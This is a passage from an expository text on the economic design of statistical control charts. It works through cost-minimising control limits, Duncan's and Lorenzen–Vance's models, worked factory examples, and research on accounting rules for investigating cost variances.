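Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, take a position close to Shewhart's. They think it is inappropriate to assume a normal distribution while engineers are still studying past data to learn how the process behaves. Once engineers are monitoring new data against an established baseline, the assumption is sometimes a useful approximation for predicting how a chart will perform. They add that probability limits usually detect changes better than three-sigma limits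 when the process isn't normal.

Some statisticians still treat the chart as a hypothesis test. In *Statistical process control via p-values*, Nguyen and Wang (2026) plot a p-value at each point instead of an average or a count. A p-value is calculated so that, if the process hasn't changed, the chance that it is α or less is at most α. The chart signals when the p-value falls to the chosen α or below, and Nguyen and Wang call this control limit the size of the test.

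Their method answers part of Wheeler's objection, because an engineer can calculate some p-values by comparing new data with a baseline sample, without choosing a family of distributions. They also prove that if each p-value remains valid whatever happened at earlier points, the average run length with no shift is at least 1/α, or 370 points for α = 0.0027. If the p-values may depend on each other in any way, the chance of a false alarm in the first m points is at most mα, and the average run length with no shift is at least (1 + 1/α)/2, or about 186 points.

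Shewhart's objection about random samples still applies, because the p-values are valid only if the engineer has sampled properly and has a sound baseline. The theorems also don't determine α, so the analyst has to choose it.

With Shewhart's Type B apparatus, for example, five defective pieces in a month trigger an alarm under three-sigma limits, but the British rule of 0.001 requires seven. The table compares the two limits, including what would happen if the defective rate rose to 3 per cent.

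| | Three-sigma limit | British 0.001 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defective pieces needed for an alarm | 5 | 7 |
| False alarm probability per month | 1.4% | 0.06% |
| Average time between false alarms | about 6 years | about 138 years |
| Detection probability per month after the rise | 46% | 16% |
| Average time to detect the rise | 2.2 months | 6.2 months |

To choose between the three-sigma limit and the British limit, a manager needs to know what each mistake costs as well as how often it will occur. A believer in probability limits would call the three-sigma limit faulty because its false alarm probability is fourteen times the intended 0.1 per cent. But the British limit would let the factory make bad apparatus for four more months on average after each such rise, while avoiding one needless search about every six years. The three-sigma limit is probably the better choice if a search takes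 an engineer one afternoon, but the British limit may be better if a search stops the production line for a week and such rises almost never happen.

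## How do costs determine a limit?

A manager who can estimate the costs of searching needlessly and of missing a real problem can calculate a limit instead of using a conventional one. The calculation is simplest for a single plotted point, when the only decision is whether to search now.

### A single decision

Suppose a point lies z sigmas above the centre line. Either only chance is acting, or the process average has risen by δ sigmas. Before the point appeared, the engineer put the probability of such a shift at π. Searching for a cause costs F if nothing is wrong and saves M, net of the search's cost, if the shift is real.

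If the plotted values follow the normal curve, a value of exactly z is exp(δz − δ²/2) times as likely with the shift as without it. This is a likelihood ratio like d/α, but for one exact position on the chart instead of all positions beyond a limit. To get the odds of a shift after seeing the point, the engineer multiplies the earlier odds, π/(1 − π), by this ratio. A search pays on average if

[π/(1 − π)] · exp(δz − δ²/2) · M > F.

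Taking logarithms and solving for z gives the rule. The engineer should search when the point lies more than k sigmas above the centre line, where

k = δ/2 + (1/δ) ln[(1 − π)F/(πM)].

The first term, δ/2, is halfway between the old average and the new one, where a point is equally likely with and without the shift. The second term moves the limit outwards when shifts are rare or needless searches are expensive, and inwards when missing a real shift is expensive.

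The table gives the limit for a shift of three sigmas that is present at one point in 100. The false alarm probability is for the upper limit only.

| Costs | k | False alarm probability | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| M is ten times F | 2.26 | 1.2% | 77% |
| M equals F | 3.03 | 0.12% | 49% |
| F is ten times M | 3.80 | 0.007% | 21% |

With equal costs the answer is almost exactly Shewhart's three, but only for this size of shift and this probability.

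Because the costs enter through a logarithm, even large errors in them move the limit only modestly. When δ is three, multiplying F/M by ten adds (ln 10)/3, or 0.77, to k, and a twofold error moves the limit by only 0.23 sigmas. Rough guesses may therefore be good enough for people who have no cost records. The false alarm rate is much more sensitive, since each step down the table divides it by ten or more. Cost errors also move the limit more when shifts are small, because the logarithm is divided by δ. A tenfold error moves k by 1.15 when δ is two and by 2.3 when δ is one.

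The probability π matters as much as the costs. If a shift is present at one point in 1,000 instead of one in 100, k rises from 3.03 to 3.80, the same increase as when F becomes ten times M. An engineer may well know π less accurately than either cost.

Equivalently, the engineer should search when the updated probability of a shift exceeds F/(F + M). This threshold is one half when the costs are equal, 9 per cent when M is ten times F, and 91 per cent when F is ten times M.

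This derivation assumes the engineer has only one chance to decide whether to search. In a factory, an engineer who doesn't search today will see another point tomorrow, and an undetected shift will keep costing money until the chart reveals it. M therefore depends on how soon that happens, which in turn depends on the limit.

### Monitoring period after period

To allow for this, let λ be the probability that a shift begins in a given period and L the loss in each period that the shift continues. While nothing is wrong, false alarms cost F·α per period on average. A shift lasts 1/d periods on average, so it costs L/d. A shift begins in a fraction λ of periods, so missed trouble costs λL/d per period. The total is approximately

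C(k) = F·α(k) + λL/d(k).

The formula assumes that shifts are rare enough for the process to be unshifted nearly all the time. It also assumes that each shift begins at the start of a period and lasts until the next search, which always finds it. The formula omits the cost of justified searches because that cost hardly depends on k. Each shift leads to one successful search, whether early or late.

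The formula can be used to choose between three-sigma limits and the British limits for Shewhart's Type B apparatus. The British limits save about 0.0134F a month in false alarms, but their four-month delay in detecting a rise to 3 per cent defective costs 4λL a month on average. They are therefore cheaper only if F is more than about 300 times λL. If such a rise begins once in five years, λ is 1/60, and the British limits are cheaper only if a needless search costs more than about five months of making the bad apparatus.

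Suppose a factory plots one point a day on a chart, and the points follow the normal curve. A needless search costs $1,000. A shift in the process costs $10,000 a day, and one begins every 1,000 days on average. The table gives C(k), the average cost per day, for a chart with limits on both sides of the center line.

| k | Shift of 2 sigmas | Shift of 3 sigmas |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $65 | $57 |
| 2.5 | $45 | $27 |
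| 3 | $66 | $23 |
| 3.5 | $150 | $33 |
| 4 | $440 | $63 |

False alarms account for most of the cost at the top of the table, and missed shifts account for nearly all of it at the bottom. Zou (2000), in *An economic Shewhart control chart adjustment strategy for the twenty-first century*, used a more detailed model and also found that the cost fell to a single minimum and then rose as k increased.

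Setting the slope of C(k) to zero gives the best limit:

k = δ/2 + (1/δ) ln[2F·d²/(λL)].

The 2 is there because chance can push a point past either limit, while a shift pushes points towards only one. Since d depends on k, the engineer has to solve the equation by trial and error, which takes a few rounds on a calculator. Here the best k is 2.49 for a shift of two sigmas and 2.87 for a shift of three. Three-sigma limits cost 2 per cent more than the best limits if the shift is three sigmas, and 47 per cent more if it is two.

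The equation has the same form as the one for a single decision. At any moment, the probability that a shift is present is about λ/d, because shifts begin at rate λ and last 1/d periods. Finding a shift now instead of waiting for the chart saves about L/d. The product, λL/d², replaces πM.

This also changes what happens with small shifts. If one point is all the evidence there will ever be, costs are equal and π is 1 per cent, the limit for a one-sigma shift is 5.1 sigmas, so the engineer would almost never search. With daily monitoring at the costs above, the best limit is only 2.03. A small shift stays hidden for a long time, so it is more likely to be present at any moment and costs more in total if nobody looks. (In practice a small shift usually also has a smaller L, which moves the limit back out.)

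In *Control charts*, Zempléni, Véber and colleagues (2004) developed a model very close to C(k) for a Portuguese pulp and paper plant. They divide the process into four states, according to whether a shift is present and whether the chart gives an alarm, and calculate how often it is in each. Their costs are F, L and the cost of taking a sample. They let a shift begin partway through an interval, which reduces the loss by the same amount for every k and so does not change the best limit. Their limits also widened as the shift grew.

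### Duncan's model of 1956

C(k) treats the sample size n and the sampling interval h as fixed. In *The Economic Design of X̄-Charts Used to Maintain Current Control of a Process* (1956), Acheson Duncan chose them together with k. According to Simpson and Keats's *Trade-Off Analysis vs. Constrained Optimization with an Economic Control Chart Model* (1994), Duncan's was the first fully economic model of a process with a single assignable cause, and it included a formal method for finding the minimum cost.

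If the process mean shifts by two standard deviations of the individual pieces, the shift is two sigmas on a chart of single readings but 2√5, or about 4.5, sigmas on a chart of averages of five. The engineer can therefore make any shift easy to see by paying to inspect more pieces per sample.

Duncan measured costs per hour over a cycle that starts with the process running properly and ends when engineers have found the cause of a shift. With λ and L now measured per hour, the cycle has these parts:

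1. The process runs unchanged for 1/λ hours on average.
2. A shift begins between two samples, on average τ hours after the earlier one, where τ is slightly less than h/2. The chart needs 1/d samples on average to reveal the shift, so the decisive sample comes h/d − τ hours after the shift begins.
3. Inspectors take g hours to test and plot each piece, or gn hours for the sample.
4. Engineers take D hours to find the cause.

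The last three parts add up to the time spent out of control, B = h/d − τ + gn + D. Throughout the cycle, each sample costs the factory a fixed amount a plus b per piece. The factory loses L an hour while the shift is present, and finding the shift's cause costs W. Before the shift, the factory takes an average of 1/(e^(λh) − 1) samples, or roughly 1/(λh), and each has a probability α of causing a needless search, which costs F.

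Every cycle starts afresh, so the long-run cost per hour is the average cost of a cycle divided by its average length:

(a + bn)/h + [L·B + F·α/(e^(λh) − 1) + W] / (1/λ + B).

Dividing by the full cycle length removes the assumption that the process is nearly always unshifted. If h is one hour and B is short compared with 1/λ, the parts that depend on k reduce to C(k).

Murthy and Rambabu (1997), in *Design & Application of Economical Process Control Charts*, criticised Duncan for leaving out the time and cost of repair and for assuming that production always continues during a search.

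### A worked example

Douglas Montgomery's textbook on quality control applies Duncan's model to glass soft-drink bottles. If the walls are too thin, the pressure during filling bursts the bottle. The example's inputs also appear in *R/ecoDesign.R*, part of a software package that Weicheng Zhu and Changsoon Park described in 2013.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Size of shift | 2 standard deviations of single bottles |
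| Shift rate λ | 0.05 per hour, or one every 20 hours |
| Loss rate L | $100 per hour |
| Search cost F | $50 |
| Cost W of dealing with a real cause | $25 |
| Cost of a sample | $1 plus $0.10 per bottle |
| Time to test and plot one bottle | 0.0167 hours, or one minute |
| Time D to find the cause | 1 hour |

Suppose the plant samples five bottles every 0.8 hours and uses three-sigma limits. The shift is 2√5 = 4.47 standard deviations of the sample mean, so each sample has a probability d = 0.93 of detecting it. The probability of a false alarm, α, is 0.0027 per sample. On average, the sample that detects the shift is taken 0.8/0.93 − 0.40 = 0.46 hours after the shift occurs. Testing takes another 0.08 hours and finding the cause takes one hour, so the process is out of control for 1.55 hours in a cycle of 21.55 hours.

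In each cycle, thin bottles cost $154.68 and dealing with the real cause costs $25. The 24.5 samples taken on average before the shift produce 0.066 false alarms, which cost $3.31. These three costs total $182.99, or $8.49 an hour. Sampling adds $1.50 every 0.8 hours, or $1.88 an hour, which brings the total to $10.37 an hour.

To find the minimum, the engineer repeats the calculation for other designs. The table changes only the limits.

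| k | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| 2 | $12.57 |
| 2.5 | $10.75 |
| 3 | $10.37 |
| 3.5 | $10.66 |
| 4 | $11.53 |

The lowest-cost combination of sample size, interval and limits is five bottles every 0.81 hours (about 49 minutes), with limits at 2.99 sigmas. It still costs $10.37 to the nearest cent. With the interval and limits re-optimized for each sample size, samples of four cost about $10.49 and samples of six about $10.38.

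The result's apparent strong support for three sigma depends on the textbook's figures. If the inspectors keep taking five bottles, the best k is about 2.5 when a false alarm costs $5 and about 3.5 when it costs $500. Raising that cost a hundredfold therefore widens the limit by about one sigma, and three sigma is in the middle of that range.

Most of the cost remains even with the best chart. Thin bottles account for $7.18 of the $10.37, and $4.64 of that arises during the hour engineers spend looking for the cause. No control limit can shorten that hour. False alarms cost only 15 cents an hour.

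### What the sampling interval changes

Duncan found the minimum by approximation. When shifts are rare, the part of the hourly cost that depends on h is close to

(a + bn + αF)/h + λL·h(1/d − 1/2).

Frequent sampling raises the first term and infrequent sampling raises the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

h = √[(a + bn + αF) / (λL(1/d − 1/2))].

For the bottles with three-sigma limits, the approximate interval is 0.75 hours, and using it instead of the exact one costs about one cent an hour. Goel, Jain and Wu (1968) later found exact answers in *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts* by reducing the problem to one equation linking n and k and another that gives h directly.

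The formula for h has a surprising consequence for the limits. With an interval of h hours, the best k is δ/2 + (1/δ) ln[2F·d²/(λLh²)]. Substituting the best h makes λ and L cancel:

k = δ/2 + (1/δ) ln[2F·d(1 − d/2)/(a + bn + αF)].

If the factory can choose how often to sample, the best limit depends on the cost of a needless search relative to the cost of a sample, and hardly at all on how often shifts occur or how much they cost. If thin bottles cost $1,000 an hour instead of $100, the inspectors should sample five bottles about every 14 minutes and leave the limits near three sigmas. When the sampling interval is fixed, for instance because the figures arrive once a month, a larger loss requires narrower limits.

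Published calculations are consistent with this. When Murthy and Rambabu increased the shift rate for a foundry, the best interval became shorter but n and k did not change. Zempléni and colleagues found that, in a version of their model with shifts of random size, the loss from an undetected shift only weakly affected the limit.

Cheap inspection partly explains why the bottle limits are so wide. The foundry made castings of which 5.85 per cent were normally defective, and Murthy and Rambabu designed a chart to detect a rise to 9.06 per cent. Inspection cost Rs 10 per sample plus Rs 2 per casting, and a false alarm cost Rs 500. The program's solution was to take samples of 28 every 1.33 hours, with limits at 2.14 sigmas. With samples of this size the rise is only about three quarters of a sigma, so each sample has roughly one chance in ten of revealing it, and wider limits would let the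 bad castings continue longer. Because the number of defective castings is a whole number, limits anywhere between about 1.9 and 2.7 sigmas lead to a search in the same cases, when five or more of the 28 are defective.

Duncan's model also assumes that a process has one assignable cause with a known effect, whereas a real process has many. Murthy and Rambabu report that Duncan, and later Chiu and Gibra, studied several causes at once and found that a single cause with averaged properties gave results close to those of the full model. Duncan's model also assumes that a shift is equally likely in every hour, however long the process has been running, which is wrong for a tool that wears out. According to Simpson and Keats, McWilliams replaced this assumption with a more flexible one and found virtually no effect on the best design or its cost.

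Another assumption is that production never ends. *A general model for the optimal economic design of X̄ charts* (1996) extends the method to runs of limited length and includes Duncan's model as a special case. Shewhart had already taken the length of the run into account in his definition of an assignable cause.

### Lorenzen and Vance's general formula

Thomas Lorenzen and Lonnie Vance published a more general version in 1986, in *The Economic Design of Control Charts*. They added the time and cost of repair, the cost of defective output while the process is running normally, and two switches that record whether production continues during a search and during a repair. If it stops during searches, false alarms make the cycle longer. The average length of the cycle becomes

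1/λ + (1 − γ)·T·α/(e^(λh) − 1) + h/d − τ + gn + D + R,

where R is the repair time, T is the length of a needless search, and γ is 1 if production continues during a search and 0 if it stops.

Lorenzen and Vance also wrote the cost in terms of average run lengths, replacing 1/α with the average run length before a shift and 1/d with the average run length after it. They said this made the method apply to all control charts, whatever statistic the engineer plots. That would include charts that combine the latest sample with earlier ones. For example, the EWMA chart plots a weighted average that gives less weight to older samples, and the CUSUM chart adds up deviations from the target.

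Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017) simulated 36 test cases in *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* and showed that the claim is wrong for charts with memory. For EWMA charts, the formula's cost differed from the simulated cost by up to 20 per cent, and the gap generally grew as the chart gave more weight to old samples. One difficulty is that a chart with memory has usually moved away from its starting value by the time a shift begins, so the run length from a fresh start is not the right one. The formula and the simulation agreed when the weight on old samples was zero, which turns an EWMA chart into a Shewhart chart, so the error doesn't affect the calculation of ordinary control limits.

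It does affect some of the advice that researchers have based on the formula. Simpson and Keats noticed that the cost is nearly flat around its minimum and suggested choosing a design with better run lengths from those that cost almost the same. In a modified version of the bottle example with a CUSUM chart, they nearly doubled the average run length with no shift, from 58 to 111 points, while raising the cost by 0.2 per cent. That difference in cost is much smaller than the errors that Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi found for EWMA charts, so the exact figure is not very reliable. The cost is also nearly flat for a Shewhart chart in the bottle example, where limits at 3.5 sigmas cost only about 3 per cent more than the minimum. Researchers have continued to use the formula for charts with memory, and *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) builds on it.

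### Acting on the probability of a shift

All these models keep k fixed, but the best limit for the single decision depends on π, which changes as evidence comes in. In *A Bayes Approach to a Quality Control Model*, published four years before Duncan's paper, Girshick and Rubin (1952) derived procedures that use this evidence to maximise income. The process they model is always in one of four states, two of which are states of repair, and moves between them with known probabilities.

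A simpler version with one good state and one bad state shows how the method works. In Taylor (1965), in *Statistical Control of a Bernoulli Process*, the operator inspects every item and keeps a running probability x that the next item will come from a machine in the bad state. If an item's quality has probability p₁ with a bad machine and p₀ with a good one, the probability that the machine was bad when it made the item is

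x′ = x·p₁ / [x·p₁ + (1 − x)·p₀].

The machine may also go bad before the next item, with probability π (here the chance of a new shift, like λ), so the new value of x is x′ + (1 − x′)π. The operator repairs the machine when x reaches a critical value. Girshick and Rubin showed that the operator needs no other information from the past.

In one of Taylor's examples, a good machine makes 1 per cent of items defective, a bad one makes 20 per cent, and the chance of going bad before each item is 2 per cent. If the first item after a repair is defective, x, the probability that the machine is bad, rises from 2 to 30 per cent. After a long run of good items, x settles at about 10 per cent, because the machine has had many chances to go bad and most items from a bad machine are good. A defective item then raises x to 70 per cent. If the critical value is 60 per cent, the operator repairs the machine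 in the second case but not in the first, whereas a Shewhart chart with a fixed limit would treat the two defective items alike.

The best critical value is again the one that minimizes the average cost of a cycle divided by its average length. It generally isn't F/(F + M), because waiting for another item can be worthwhile. The calculation is hard because x can take infinitely many values. Taylor simplified it by rounding, arguing that nobody would object if a machinist calculated the probability only to the nearest 0.01. He could then solve a finite set of equations for each critical value and compare the costs.

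In 1995, *Bayesian Process Control for Attributes* applied the approach to samples of fixed size taken at fixed intervals, as on an ordinary chart of the fraction defective. Under fairly standard cost assumptions, the current probability that the process had shifted was again the only information the engineer needed from past samples, and the best policy was still a simple control limit. However, the engineer has to supply more information than a Shewhart chart requires, including the rate at which shifts occur and the fraction defective after a shift.

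Zou studied a compromise in which the limits change once, after a chosen number of samples. His model assumes that the process is certain to shift by some known age, so a shift becomes more likely with every hour that passes without one. This favours starting with wide limits and tightening them later. The chart with changing limits was the cheapest for some combinations of costs, but for others an ordinary chart with fixed limits was best.

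## Did calculated limits do better than three sigma?

In the cost model, a calculated limit never costs more than three sigma, because the calculation picks the cheapest limit and three sigma is one of the options. But the saving may be small, and it may disappear if some of the costs are guesses.

### What factories stood to save

*Joint Economically Optimal Design of X̄ and R Control Charts* (1977) covers a process with one chart for sample averages and another for sample ranges. A computer search found the sample size, sampling interval and two sets of limits with the lowest expected cost. For several examples with large shifts, the paper also calculated the cost of Shewhart's usual design with only the sampling interval optimised. Shewhart's design cost between 0.4 and 8.2 per cent more than the calculated design. In other examples, the paper recommended the calculated design.

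Duncan's model helps to explain when the penalty is large. If the plant uses the best sampling interval for its limits, the part of the hourly cost that depends on the design is approximately

2√[λL(a + bn + αF)(1/d − 1/2)].

This part of the cost covers sampling, false alarms and the delay before a real alarm. The table gives the best k for three sizes of shift and, in brackets, how much three-sigma limits add to this part of the cost. The results hold for any shift rate and loss rate, because λL multiplies every design's cost by the same factor.

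| Cost of a needless search | Shift of 2 sigmas | Shift of 3 sigmas | Shift of 4 sigmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as 10 samples | 1.78 (68%) | 2.16 (25%) | 2.55 (5%) |
| Same as 100 samples | 2.60 (10%) | 2.84 (1%) | 3.10 (under 1%) |
| Same as 1,000 samples | 3.27 (5%) | 3.45 (18%) | 3.63 (37%) |

Three-sigma limits are too wide when searches are cheap and shifts are small, and too narrow when searches are very expensive and shifts are so large that wider limits would still catch most of them.

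The penalty is smaller as a share of the total cost, because the total includes the cost of finding and fixing real causes, which no limit changes. Three-sigma limits were almost ideal at the bottle plant because a needless search cost as much as 33 samples and the shift was 4.5 sigmas. At the foundry, a search cost only about eight samples, and the shift was only three quarters of a sigma of the plotted figure, the percentage defective in samples of 28 castings. Three-sigma limits would have required six defective castings for an alarm instead of five. That would have cut the probability of detecting the shift from about 10 to 4 per cent and added about 60 per cent to the part of the cost that depends on the design.

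The sample size can matter more than the limits. Suppose the glass at the bottle plant shifts by one standard deviation of individual bottles instead of two, and the other figures stay the same. The table gives the full cost of four designs, each with its best sampling interval.

| Bottles per sample | Limits | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 sigmas | $18.36 |
| 4 | 2.25 sigmas | $15.41 |
| 16 | 3 sigmas | $12.78 |
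| 14 | 2.6 sigmas | $12.56 |

Much of the apparent cost of using three-sigma limits comes from taking small samples. With samples of four, three-sigma limits cost 46 per cent more than the cheapest design. The plant can keep three sigma and avoid nearly all of that extra cost by taking 16 bottles about once an hour instead of four every 16 minutes, while inspecting roughly the same number of bottles.

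Many designs cost almost the same as the cheapest one. Goel and colleagues drew contours of equal cost to study this. Simpson and Keats later tried 156 combinations of sample size and decision limit for a CUSUM chart with a very small shift. Of these, 37 cost within 2 per cent of the minimum in an example about iron castings, and 63 did in a version of the bottle example.

For small shifts, changing the type of chart may save more than changing k. In *Economic control chart policies for monitoring variables*, Saniga, McWilliams and colleagues compared a CUSUM chart with a Shewhart chart of averages for many combinations of costs. They identified regions where the CUSUM chart had an "overwhelming cost advantage".

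### Too many false alarms

In 1986 the statistician William Woodall argued that cost-minimising charts may allow too many false alarms. According to Simpson and Keats's summary of his criticisms, these would lead engineers to make unnecessary adjustments to the process, which would increase its variation. He also thought such charts were needlessly insensitive to small shifts, and that the models left out what managers and workers do to change the costs.

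The numbers support him on false alarms. Three of the cheapest designs that Simpson and Keats calculated averaged only 58, 42 and 17 points between false alarms, compared with 370 for three-sigma limits. The cheapest chart for the foundry would give a false alarm about once in 46 samples, or every 61 working hours.

In a cost model, every false alarm costs the same amount, F, and engineers investigate each alarm as carefully as the last. In practice, they may stop looking after finding nothing several times. In the earlier example with $1,000 searches and a shift of two sigmas, limits at 2.5 sigmas cost $45 a day and three-sigma limits cost $66. Suppose the extra false alarms lead engineers to ignore half of all alarms from the narrower limits. They spend half as much on needless searches, but real shifts last twice as long, and the cost rises to $71 a day, which is more than three-sigma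 limits cost if engineers still investigate every alarm.

Nobody measured how quickly engineers lose trust in a chart, so the figure of one half is only an illustration. A manager could allow for the effect by raising F, but would have to guess by how much.

In 1989 Erwin Saniga proposed minimising cost subject to limits on the error rates. An engineer sets a maximum false alarm probability and a minimum probability of detecting a given shift, then looks for the cheapest design that meets both. In the bottle example with the smaller shift, keeping the false alarm probability at or below 0.27 per cent raises the cost by less than 2 per cent, from $12.56 to $12.78 an hour. The increase is small because the plant can take larger samples.

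*Statistically constrained economic design of the EWMA control chart* also found no significant increase in cost from such constraints. They gave better protection when the shift was not the size the engineer expected, which matters because a real process can shift by different amounts. (An engineer can also put several possible shifts into the cost model itself, as Montgomery, Heikes and Mance (1975), in *Economic Design of Fraction Defective Control Charts*, did for charts of the fraction defective.)

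Requiring very fast detection can be expensive, however. In a casting example, Simpson and Keats found that requiring detection within eight samples on average added very little to the minimum cost, but requiring it within four added about 30 per cent. They objected that engineers often choose such constraints arbitrarily and don't see what they cost. They preferred to calculate the cheapest design first and then look at others that cost nearly the same.

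### Costs that nobody knew

Deming had a more basic objection to economic design, which was that managers don't know many of the costs that matter most. He also wanted them to keep reducing variation instead of calculating how many defects to tolerate. Simpson and Keats replied that Deming himself had developed a cost model for inspecting samples. His model shows that he didn't reject all cost calculations, but it doesn't provide the unknown costs needed to design a control chart.

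His objection matters less where the cost curve is flat. At the bottle plant, overestimating the cost of a needless search tenfold would add only about 3 per cent to the total cost. The same mistake would add more if shifts were small or searches were cheap.

The model itself can also be wrong. *Realistic economic design of Shewhart control charts* found that an earlier model, which used assumptions Duncan published in 1971, substantially underestimated the average cost. That error could mislead a manager deciding whether a chart is worth running, though it doesn't necessarily change the best limit.

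Few factories seem to have used economic design. *An economic comparison of inspection and control charting using simulation* (1997) says that none of the analytical methods was widely used in practice. Dausman (1998), in *Economic design of X control charts*, blamed this on the methods being hard to understand and implement. Both accounts are based on researchers' impressions rather than counts of firms.

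### When should an accountant investigate?

Accountants might seem better placed to calculate limits, since they already record costs in dollars. Many manufacturers set a standard cost for each operation and compare it with the actual cost. This section calls the difference an overrun, because the accounting term, cost variance, could be confused with statistical variance. Like a point on a control chart, an overrun may be due to chance or to something a manager can correct, such as faulty equipment.

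In the 1950s and 1960s, several writers suggested using control charts to decide which cost overruns to investigate. *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances* objected that these methods did not explicitly consider the cost of an investigation or the benefit of correcting the cause, and tried to include both.

Harold Bierman, Lawrence Fouraker and Robert Jaedicke had proposed in 1961 that a manager should investigate if the cost of the investigation is less than the benefit of a correction multiplied by the probability that there is something to correct. If an investigation costs $30 and a correction is worth $100, the manager should investigate when that probability exceeds 30 per cent. This rule gives the same threshold as F/(F + M) for a single decision, because the $100 is the benefit before subtracting the $30 cost of the investigation.

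Koehler (1967), in *An Evaluation of Conventional and Statistical Methods of Accounting Variance Control*, pointed out that the three men had used p in two senses without noticing. In their worked example, p was the probability that chance would produce such a large overrun, but in their description of the rule, it was the probability that chance had caused the overrun the manager was looking at.

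Using a tail probability as p, the probability that the process is in control, can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a two-sigma shift is present in one month in 20, and this month's overrun is exactly two sigmas. Chance alone produces an overrun at least that large 2.3 per cent of the time. A manager who uses this figure as p will put the probability of trouble at almost 98 per cent and investigate. The correct probability, from the likelihood ratio, is only 28 per cent, so the manager should leave the process alone.

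### A thousand invented jobs

Koehler tested both versions of the rule in a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University. He invented records for 1,000 jobs in a meat-cutting operation with a standard time of 245 minutes. In 600 of the jobs, only chance affected the times, which had a standard deviation of 7.8 minutes. The other 400 had assignable causes, such as dull knives, illness or an improved method.

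He compared seven rules for setting limits, including a cut-off 10 per cent from the standard, which accountants commonly used. He tried each rule with four inspection plans and on both sides of the standard, because an unusually fast job might reveal a better way of working. To rank two rules, he compared the extra cost of investigating under the narrower limit with the extra savings from finding causes sooner.

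The 10 per cent cut-off came last in six of the eight comparisons. Its ranks totaled 52.5, compared with 13 for the best rule, which used the costs of both errors and the frequency of each cause. In one comparison, replacing the cut-off with the next-worst rule added $836 to the cost of investigations and saved $20,364. The correct version of Bierman, Fouraker and Jaedicke's rule came second overall, and the mistaken version came sixth.

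The table gives the upper limits, converted into sigmas of the quantity that the accountant plots.

| Inspection plan | 10 per cent cut-off | Top-ranked limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every job | 3.2 sigmas | 1.9 sigmas |
| Every tenth job | 3.2 sigmas | about 1.3 sigmas |
| Averages of five, covering every job | 7.2 sigmas | 2.6 sigmas |
| One average of five in every 50 jobs | 7.2 sigmas | 0.9 sigmas |

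None of the top-ranked limits was as wide as three sigma. The best limits were narrower when the accountant checked fewer jobs, because a cause missed at one check would continue longer before the next.

Koehler criticised the customary two- and three-sigma limits as arbitrary and hoped to show that they were not always the best. The only control-chart rule he ranked was supposed to give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, which puts the limits at about two sigmas. But for averages of five, his upper limit of 255.8 minutes was 3.1 sigmas from the standard, apparently because of an arithmetical slip. The rule ranked sixth of seven under both plans that used averages. When the accountant checked every job separately, the limit was about two sigmas, as intended, and the rule tied for second.

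These results favour calculated limits more than a real trial probably would. Koehler computed the limits from the same invented figures that he used to judge them, as if a manager knew every cost and probability exactly. He also assumed that 40 per cent of the jobs had a cause to find, which made investigations unusually likely to succeed.

The criticism of percentage cut-offs doesn't depend on those assumptions. The average time for all 1,000 jobs was 251 minutes, only 2.4 per cent above the standard, so a manager applying the 10 per cent rule to a summary report would have done nothing. Yet those six extra minutes are about 24 sigmas for an average of 1,000 jobs. A percentage rule doesn't account for the normal scatter or the number of jobs in the average.

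### Simple rules against complex ones

Later accounting models used evidence from earlier months. Gribbin's *Analysis of the Distribution Properties of Cost Variances and Their Effects* (1989) describes how they developed. In 1969 Thomas Dyckman proposed updating the probability of trouble each month and investigating when it became high enough to justify the expense. His model ignored the costs and benefits of later investigations.

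Robert Kaplan added these in the same year. Each month, his model compares the total expected cost of investigating now with that of waiting, assuming the manager makes the best decision in every later month. The manager investigates once the probability of trouble reaches the point where the two costs are equal. Finding that point requires dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final period.

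David Dittman and Prem Prakash returned to a fixed limit in 1978. They calculated the monthly cost above which a manager should investigate, regardless of earlier months. Their rule is in effect an economically designed control chart. Gribbin reports that it saved nearly as much as Kaplan's method, which takes earlier months into account.

In *A Simulation Analysis of Alternative Cost Variance Investigation Models*, Magee (1976) tested simple and complex rules on simulated costs. According to Gribbin, Kaplan's rule was the cheapest of the realistic ones, but not much better than investigating every overrun of more than two standard deviations.

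Gribbin ran similar simulations. In two of the cases, monthly costs had a standard deviation of $20, a shift added $50 a month until somebody investigated, and an investigation cost $60. The table gives the average yearly total of overruns and investigation costs over 200 simulated years.

| Rule | 10% chance of a shift each month | 30% chance of a shift each month |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate every overrun | $446 | $644 |
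| Overruns above 10 per cent | $323 | $551 |
| Overruns above 1 sigma | $229 | $475 |
| Overruns above 2 sigmas | $151 | $434 |
| Dyckman's updated probability | $161 | $415 |
| Dittman and Prakash's fixed limit | $166 | $430 |
| Perfect knowledge of shifts | $127 | $407 |

Here the 10 per cent cut-off caused too many investigations, but in Koehler's example it caused too few. The same percentage can be less than one sigma for a cost that fluctuates widely and more than three sigma for a steady one.

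The two-sigma rule did about as well as the complex ones. Its small lead in the first column is probably luck, because yearly costs varied so much that an average over 200 years could easily be off by $10. In the long run it can't beat Dittman and Prakash's limit, which is by definition the cheapest fixed limit.

Gribbin tested no three-sigma rule, but the same assumptions are enough to work out its long-run cost. Suppose a shift begins with probability λ in each month and lasts until an overrun exceeds the limit. The proportion of months with a shift is then

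λ / [1 − (1 − λ)(1 − d)].

The yearly cost follows from this proportion, the monthly cost of a shift and the number of investigations. The next table compares the costs of two-sigma and three-sigma limits with the lowest costs Gribbin calculated, assuming a 10 per cent chance of a shift each month.

| Monthly cost of a shift | Cost of an investigation | Cheapest limit | 2 sigmas | 3 sigmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
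| $50 | $60 | $166 | $166 | $218 |
| $50 | $10 | $89 | $97 | $169 |
| $20 | $60 | $152 | $156 | $213 |
| $20 | $10 | $70 | $108 | $202 |

Three sigma costs 31 per cent more than the best limit in the first row and nearly three times as much as the best limit in the last. The manager gets only one figure a month and can't take a larger sample, so a real shift can go unnoticed for a long time. Shifts are also frequent. With the costs in the first row, three sigma would be the cheapest limit only if a shift began about once in 58 years.

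In four of Gribbin's 18 cases, the cheapest policy was never to investigate, so no limit was worth using. For example, if a shift costs $20 a month and has a 50% chance of returning within a month of being corrected, spending $30 to correct it wastes money.

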